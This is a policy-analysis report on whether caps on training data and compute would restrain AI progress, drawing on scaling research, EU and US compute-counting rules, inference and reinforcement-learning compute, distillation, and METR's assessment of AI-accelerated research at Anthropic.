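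The same group also reports a 17.5-fold data saving in mathematics, but this excludes the trillions of tokens Meta had already used to train the starting model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters. The group trained it on 4 billion more tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion more tokens averaged 39.2%.

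When training data is limited, more compute can stop helping unless the training settings change with it. Baron, Berman and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026). With an earlier recipe that kept the settings fixed, loss fell to 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP, then rose as compute increased. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of each run and added ensembles, loss was 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20.

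Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report the largest saving in data in *q0*. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles. They saved a copy at the end of each cycle and trained later copies partly to imitate the one before. After 256 passes over the text, the combined copies matched an ordinary recipe given 12 times as much text, and after 960 passes they matched one given 12.9 times as much. A plain ensemble had already matched an ordinary recipe given about 10 times as much text, so most of the gain came from older ideas.

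That last version used about 10^21 FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the compute-optimal model for a single pass over 100 million tokens has about 7 million parameters. Training it would take 4 × 10^15 FLOP, so Mandal and colleagues used roughly 250,000 times as much compute on the same text.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to restore a randomly hidden share of the tokens in a passage from the visible ones on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. To write, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. Each training pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a different prediction task each time it sees the same passage.

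Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes over the data. The best diffusion model reached a lower loss of 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. On a single pass, diffusion models do much worse, and earlier studies found that they need up to 16 times the compute of autoregressive models.

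*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal on a larger scale. The researchers trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Later experiments suggest that the ordinary models did worse mainly because they had too little regularization. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model scored 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so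 the two were about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with suitable regularization.

Other teams got different results. Ni and colleagues added noise to the ordinary model's inputs and parameters, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Prabhudesai's team tried hiding tokens from ordinary models without success. Training them on 16 different word orders brought them close to diffusion models. But that team kept weight decay at its usual low value throughout.

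Xu and colleagues also applied the useful part of diffusion to an ordinary model by training it on both the normal text and a copy with some tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The savings from diffusion and regularization evidently overlap, so multiplying them would overstate how far a developer could cut the data.

### Filtered and synthetic data

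A cap on training tokens would reward developers for choosing their text carefully, since discarded text would not count toward it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections. They also found that mixing Python code into English text doubled the effective amount of data, even for tests in ordinary language. Min describes 2025 work by Fang and colleagues, who found that training for several passes on filtered text can beat training on an unfiltered collection ten times as large, given equal compute and suitable weight decay.

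Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. If that model was trained on far more data than a cap allows, its output passes on some of what it learned from the extra data. A cap on collected text would not account for this unless it also counted the data used to train that model.

Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, used it to generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and synthetic text together. The second model did better than the first and about matched their estimate for an infinitely large model trained with regularization alone. The synthetic text drew on no outside knowledge, so the gain came from using the original text better.

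Training on rewritten versions of a text can also work better than repeating the original. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared ten training passes over the same encyclopedia text with one pass over ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on short factual questions was about 24% with repetition and 29% with rewriting.

Some synthetic data needs no text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing 44 million games against itself. This works where a program can check the result, as in games and much of mathematics and programming. For language, some researchers train on artificial sequences, such as those generated by formal grammars, before training on real text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats this as an alternative to regularization and ensembles, because all three use compute to make up for missing text.

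Generating synthetic text takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, could generate a trillion tokens with about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. If a suitable model already exists, developers can generate large amounts of synthetic data even under a strict compute cap.

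### Data caps with and without a compute cap

Most of these methods spend compute to save data, so a data cap is weakest when compute is unlimited. The DeepMind constants and the repetition formula give a rough comparison:

| Limit | Training | Lowest predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 tokens only | one pass | 1.87 |
| 10^12 tokens only | unlimited passes | 1.77 |
| 10^24 FLOP only | one pass | 1.91 |
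| Both | one pass | 1.93 |
| Both | four passes | 1.91 |

The first two rows assume an infinitely large model that does not overfit. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for scarce text grows with model size, which the DeepMind formula cannot represent, so those two values are probably too low.

Adding a compute cap therefore makes the data cap much stricter, but adding a data cap of 10^12 tokens to a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP changes little. With that much compute, the best model would have about 41 billion parameters and be trained on 4 trillion tokens, and training on four passes over 1 trillion tokens is almost as good as training on 4 trillion different ones.

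The data cap would have to be much lower to matter. Ensembles and diffusion could not fully make up for it, because the compute at which they become worthwhile rises with roughly the square of the amount of text. According to Baron and colleagues, a developer with U tokens of text should start using ensembles at about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP. For 10^12 tokens, that is about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, ensembles would be worthwhile only with fewer than about 28 billion tokens. The equivalent formula from Prabhudesai and colleagues puts the limit for diffusion at 10 billion tokens, although the larger experiment by Ni and colleagues suggests that it may be nearer 70 billion. These are long extrapolations, because the formulas come from experiments with at most 400 million tokens.

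Suppose a treaty allowed 10^24 FLOP and 10 billion tokens. A 13-fold data saving would make the text as useful as 130 billion tokens, still far short of the 4 trillion that a developer would otherwise use. Together, the two caps would restrict developers severely, unless they could use synthetic text from older models or build models that learn as efficiently as people do.

### The argument from human learning

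People are the main reason to think that far greater savings are possible. The argument has four steps:

1. A child hears on the order of 10^8 words while growing up.
2. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 in 30 years.
3. A computer with the right algorithm could learn what the brain learns from similar data with a similar number of operations.
4. Human-level AI is therefore possible with about 10^24 FLOP and very little text, so the proposed caps would not prevent it.

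A child hears about 100 million words. Reading adds to that, but most adults probably stay below a billion. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 12 trillion words, assuming three quarters of a word per token, which is 120,000 times what a child hears.

The second step relies on Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His main method starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 connections between neurons, each of which passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough.

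Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the range for a lifetime is 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for training starting at the bottom of this range and ban training outright above the middle, 10^24 FLOP. The top is the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws.

Steven Byrnes expects such an algorithm to replace language models eventually. He writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that its abilities would not depend on training data, and that an efficient version would need very little compute to get from an untrained state to human-level AI. Researchers could then test new versions quickly, so he expects rapid progress once someone finds the basic idea. If he is right, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take effect too late to stop that progress, and a data cap would not restrict it.

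Byrnes has a low estimate of how much language models have gained from better learning algorithms since the transformer. He takes this as indirect evidence that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows, which would also make a new approach efficient early on. He adds that such comparisons are not strong evidence, and that the whole argument depends on his estimate being right.

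MIRI accepts that its cap might be too high. Its researchers write in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. They describe the cap of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that the algorithms and data available before the agreement would not be enough to train one within that limit.

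### Evolution, the senses and the missing algorithm

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, including its wiring, its drives and the order in which its abilities develop. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, estimated that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed about 10^41 operations. If researchers had to repeat evolution's whole search, human-level AI would be out of reach under any cap.

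Engineers may be able to skip most of evolution's search, since they don't have to rely on random mutation. The human genome's 3 billion base pairs can hold at most about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to store what an adult knows but ample space for a very good learning algorithm. An estimate based on one human lifetime leaves out the search needed to find one.

Children also learn from much more than words. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibers. If each carries one byte a second, a four-year-old with 16,000 waking hours has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, more than the text used to train Llama 3.1. LeCun uses this comparison to argue for training on video, as his JEPA systems do. However, much of this data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently. Children can also touch things, ask questions and learn what their own actions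 do, none of which a fixed collection of text allows. So 10^8 words may be enough only for a learner that also has a body and other people to talk to.

The brain estimate could be wrong by a large factor too, because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters for computation. Carlsmith gives a chance of up to 10% that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 FLOP per second, or over 10^30 FLOP in 30 years. He also estimated only the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks. Multiplying that by a lifetime assumes that a machine could learn the tasks with the same compute, on the first attempt.

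The third step is the weakest, because no known algorithm learns as people do. Mandal and colleagues cut training data 12.9-fold, which covers about one of the five orders of magnitude by which Llama 3.1's training data exceeds a child's.

Human learning therefore counts against data caps more than against compute caps. It shows that language does not require trillions of words. On compute, Carlsmith's central figure is only about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, so matching the brain would take a much better algorithm but not a much smaller training run. The brain also seems to trade compute for data. It performs about 10^16 operations for every word a child hears, while Meta spent about 3 × 10^12 per word on Llama 3.1. (Much of the brain's effort goes into seeing and moving, so the comparison is loose.)

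### BabyLM: training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, tests how well models learn from as many words as a child hears. Entrants may use 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the category. The organizers supply a collection of text, much of it speech, such as conversations with children and film subtitles. It also includes books and simple encyclopedia articles. The tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair and answering questions about short passages.

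The first round drew more than 30 entries. In their *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models outscored some models trained on trillions of words. This shows that a modified transformer can learn a great deal of grammar from 100 million words. But the tests require little factual knowledge or long reasoning, so the result does not show that the winners match large language models in general. Many entrants also tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text before hard text, mostly without success.

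In 2024 the best entry combined predicting the next word with filling in hidden words, much as Xu and colleagues later did. No entry trained on both images and text beat the organizers' own models, so richer sensory data has not yet brought the expected benefit. The organizers also found that scores rose strongly with training compute, even though everyone in a category had the same number of words. From 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes over the text, which restricts compute but still allows models of any size.

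## Which sources of capability does a training-compute count miss?

A count of training compute misses the long reasoning that a finished model does before it answers. If the model learned from a stronger model's outputs, the count can also miss the compute used to train that stronger model. It usually includes reinforcement learning, but counts each operation the same as in ordinary training, even though reinforcement learning has recently improved models far more per operation. Lower numerical precision loosens limits on chips without changing the operation count, and neither it nor the other methods require a new architecture.

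### What counts towards the European total

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines allow their estimate to be off by up to 30%.

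| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | yes |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged or built on | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no, though lawyers disagree |
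| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | no |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | no |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | no |
| Answering users after release | no |

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

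The revoked American executive order counted fewer kinds of compute. It included pre-training and later training but not generating synthetic data, as Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind explain in a joint article. Generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, although phi-4 is an extreme case.

### Inference compute and longer reasoning

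A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so an answer with ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times the compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a 10,000-token answer takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP. The model would have to write about 4.5 billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did.

A developer can also let the model try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

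1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, one attempt succeeds 5% of the time and fifty attempts succeed 92% of the time.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two amounts of inference compute. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the compute. The extra inference roughly halved the errors without changing the model's training. The gain per operation was small, but generating even a thousand 10,000-token answers to one question with DeepSeek-V3 would take less than a millionth of the compute used to train it.

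Tools can also make a model more capable after training. Epoch AI and its co-authors found that o3 did considerably better with tools than without them. They also cite Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to outside programs and databases.

According to Ansari's review, the compute thresholds in Europe's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code don't count inference compute. The review suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the o3 result can't confirm it because nobody trained a larger model to match the higher score.

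European law still lets the Commission take inference into account after the compute count. The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It also advises providers who contest a model's classification to describe the model's expected tool use and the length of text it will handle.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

To train R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had the model try each problem several times and compared each attempt's score r_i with the average for that problem:

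A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an A_i of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

If D counts the generated tokens, the 6ND rule includes the compute for training on them but not for generating them, so it misses about a quarter of the total. The European definition should include generation, since it contributes to the model's capabilities.

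R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, before this training and 71% after 8,000 steps of it. According to Epoch AI's article, the training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding that to the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 gives roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the European threshold.

OpenAI's o1 shows a similar gain. GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on, scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while o1 at its high setting scored 77%. The additional training was probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Under the DeepMind scaling law, spending 10% more on pre-training would have removed only about 1.5% of the loss above the floor. (The comparison also includes o1's longer reasoning, so the training alone does not explain the whole gain.)

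A plain sum of operations therefore understates what such models can do. Adjusting the threshold would correct for steady progress in pre-training, but Epoch AI and its co-authors doubt this would be enough when developers keep changing how they divide their compute. The group doesn't know how to weight the different kinds of compute, because little research shows how much each adds to capability or how they interact.

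Reinforcement learning may not remain a small share of training compute. According to the same article, reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew 4× to 5× a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would catch up in about ten months. After that, further increases in reinforcement learning would noticeably raise the total that regulators count.

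The Commission's guidelines apply a different rule when another company does the extra training. That company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have fallen below that threshold, despite its effect on the mathematics score. California's SB 53 instead adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

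### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. That is the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation. Had it done so again, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

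Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. In its rough example, GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training would give equal performance. OpenAI could have applied those methods to a larger model, but the extra experiments and training problems would have taken more time than it had while competitors were releasing better coding models.

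These estimates cover only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024.

Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of them probably stayed below 6 × 10^25. They exceeded the European threshold but not the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The same trend analysis projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

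Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction remains untested because, as far as we know, there is no public figure for the model's training compute. We also know of no public figures for the other leading closed models of 2026.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

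Ordinary training tells a model only which token came next in a text. In distillation, a teacher model can supply a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match them:

loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum is over all tokens v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. After "The capital of Australia is", the text provides only "Canberra", but a teacher might assign 90% probability to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and the rest to other words, so the student gets more information from each token. If only the teacher's written answers are available, the student trains on those instead.

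DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 to 47.0%, while distillation, which meant training it on solutions written with R1, raised the score to 72.6%. Companies also distill their own models, as Meta did when it used a larger model called Behemoth to train its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models. How much distillation has contributed to Chinese laboratories' progress is disputed.

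The training compute counted under a legal cap depends heavily on whether it includes the teacher model's compute. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B supplies for a trillion tokens. Training the student takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The teacher's predictions take 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and its training had already taken 3.8 × 10^25, so the student's training is about 0.1% of the total.

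The Commission's annex includes private synthetic data, which should cover the teacher model's predictions, but excludes the teacher's training. Technology's Legal Edge, however, reads the guidelines as also counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled or compressed version is a general-purpose model.

Part of the disagreement may be about who makes the smaller version. The guidelines treat everything a provider does after a large pre-training run as further development of the same model, so a company's smaller version of its own model might inherit the original's legal status. But the annex excludes the teacher's training even where teacher and student count as the same model, so the smaller version's status is unclear.

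The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

### Numerical precision

Computers can store each number in a neural network with 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take less memory, and a chip can multiply more of them at once. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

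Nvidia reported in September 2025 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the multiplications with 4-bit numbers. The model had a slightly higher loss than a version trained with 8-bit numbers, but scored about the same on MMLU-Pro (62.58% compared with 62.62%). By the 6ND rule, both runs took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, although 4-bit multiplications run at least twice as fast as 8-bit ones on Nvidia's newer chips.

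The European guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can finish sooner or use fewer chips but can't perform more operations under a FLOP limit. If the lower precision makes the model slightly worse, the limit becomes slightly stricter in effect.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also roughly doubles the operations available under a chip limit. The American measure of total processing performance multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 gets almost the same score at either precision. The roughly 760 H100s allowed without a licence could perform just under 10^25 operations a year with 16-bit numbers, but about 1.9 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers at the same share of peak speed.

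Precision also affects estimates of training compute from hardware records. The Commission's formula is

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed and U the share of that speed achieved. One of its examples is a model that took 370,000 H100 hours, which comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 16-bit speed and 50% utilisation. At 8-bit speed it would be 1.3 × 10^24, so an inspector has to know the precision as well as the chip hours.

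### Limits on hardware and total compute

Most of the uncounted work still needs a lot of hardware. OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. In 2025, it split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A limit on one training run leaves out both the experiments and the serving. A limit on a company's chips or total operations would include them, along with the training of reward models and of any teacher model the company trained itself.

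By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. A cap on the company's total computing would restrict it much more than a cap of 10^26 operations on each run, because a per-run cap would allow many runs.

Hardware limits are much less effective against small-scale use of a finished model. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities, have enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers. At a tenth of their peak 16-bit speed, they could generate about 20,000 tokens a second. That is far too little to serve a billion people, but enough for a small group to have the model reason at length. Distillation is also hard to restrict this way when the teacher model already exists, because training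 the student may take few chips.

Regulators could check chip use more easily than the details of each training method. Cloud companies' billing records cover inference as well as training, but they omit data centres that companies run for themselves and don't combine a customer's use across several providers, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Chips that securely count their own operations could cover these gaps. Estimates cited in the same review suggest that these chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of them were in use.

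## Would algorithms keep improving if compute were capped?

Algorithms would probably keep improving under a compute cap, because researchers developed most of the published methods with far less compute than the models that later used them. How much progress would slow depends on whether the cap covers only individual training runs or also the chips used for experiments. Past rates of improvement are a poor guide to progress under a cap, since researchers achieved them while their compute grew several-fold a year, and some of the gains grew with compute. Researchers now also use AI models in this work, but it is unclear how far the models could make up for experiments that a cap would prevent.

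### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop methods that are now common. He listed 36 pre-training methods used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their direct predecessors. For each method, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips, where the paper gave it.

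| Method | Purpose | Total FLOP | Chip speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | compares tokens with each other | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | simplifies normalization | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | spreads training data and parameters over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
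| FlashAttention (2022) | computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

These amounts are small by today's standards. Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed could repeat all the original transformer experiments in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 methods used almost no compute, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Researchers can check such a method without training a whole model, but may need many chips, as with ZeRO.

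For the other methods, the compute used grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), or about a hundredfold in five years. Chip speed grew 2.14× a year, but computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3×, so researchers were also spending more. The compute for notable models grew faster still, at about 4× a year, or about a thousandfold in five years, so the experiments were getting smaller relative to the largest models.

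Barnett then found that capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed about half of the methods, as would a limit of eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty is looser, with limits of 10^24 FLOP for a single run and 16 H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he expects American export controls on chips to have little effect on it in rival countries.

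His count probably overstates what a hardware limit would prevent, because it rules out any method whose original researchers used faster hardware than the limit allows, even if they could have done the same work on fewer chips over a longer time. Eight H100s would use up the entire GPT-2 budget in about a week.

If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research. But the trend reflects how much compute researchers chose to use as their budgets grew, which may be much more than they needed. It implies about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the median method in 2026, whereas the largest Mamba-3 models, from that year, took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP each.

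### What the catalogue leaves out

Published papers rarely mention every idea that failed, so Barnett treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed. He also had no access to the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he left out reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

Counting the share of methods that survive a cap also gives every method equal weight, however useful it is. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The transformer would have survived either of Barnett's hypothetical caps. But by the 6ND rule, training Chinchilla took nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the GPT-2 budget, though DeepMind could still have trained it under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

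The nine methods that used almost no compute also raise the share that would have fit under the GPT-2 cap. If Barnett's half includes all nine, only about a third of the other methods would have fit.

### Can researchers trust small experiments?

A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Barnett warns that confirming that a method works at scale can take much more compute than discovering it, and that only some of the papers he used include such a test.

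Developers have drawn wrong conclusions from small experiments before. One example is the Kaplan rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Another is MiniMax's hybrid M1 model, whose weakness at reasoning appeared only at larger scale.

Others have predicted larger runs well. Ant Group's formula for mixtures of experts gave roughly the right saving for a model trained with about 17 times as much compute as any run used to fit it. So predicting loss at ten times the compute seems feasible when researchers tune the settings at each size, though reasoning ability is harder to predict.

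A cap on single runs makes large confirmation runs less necessary. A developer barred from training above 10^24 FLOP doesn't need to know whether a method works at 10^26, and can still test it at the largest size allowed. They would miss methods whose advantage appears only above the cap, but those methods would not help below it.

A cap on total compute is harder to work around. Suppose a developer had 10^24 FLOP a year for everything. One full-size test would use the whole budget, so the developer would have to rely on small experiments and accept that some of the results would not hold in the final model.

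### Can more research labor replace compute?

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can still add researchers, or AI systems that do some of their work. How much this helps depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research output R is

R = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)  with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labor, and a is the weight given to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough extra labor can raise output as far as one likes. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and output has a ceiling as long as compute stays fixed. With a = 0.5 and constant compute, the formula gives:

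| σ | Output with 10× the labor | Output with 100× the labor |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× |

Economists often estimate σ from prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and companies respond by using twice as much of it per researcher, σ is 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they call a first empirical estimate for frontier AI research, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labor are strong substitutes. In the alternative, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more and more compute, σ is close to zero. They had limited data, particularly on research compute and wages, and hope to run randomized trials.

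The second model is more favorable to a cap, but the result depends on what the cap covers. If the largest training runs and research compute both grow fourfold, researchers can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. If a cap stopped single runs from growing, a developer who kept buying chips could run more full-size experiments each year, and compute might become less of a bottleneck than it is today. A cap on the number of chips would limit the number of experiments. Research could continue at the pace those chips allowed, but with σ near zero, a million AI researchers would not speed it up.

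*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor could grow without more chips. In the model, a 1% advance in technology gives η% more AI research work from the same compute and shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by μ%. The tasks are complements, so the ones AI cannot do limit the gains from the rest. The model also accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ, the parameter for this, is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only 41%. The model covers only the replacement of human thinking and leaves other uses of compute to later research, so it doesn't settle whether experiments would be the bottleneck.

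AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this inference compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labor, experimental compute, training compute and good data. If chips were capped, a laboratory would have to divide its supply between running these systems and testing their ideas.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

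The most detailed evidence on AI-assisted research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, according to METR, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

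METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

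The estimate depends on how one analyzes the scores. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1× to 2.9× across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4× when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration convincing, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

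METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for about 0.2. Those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

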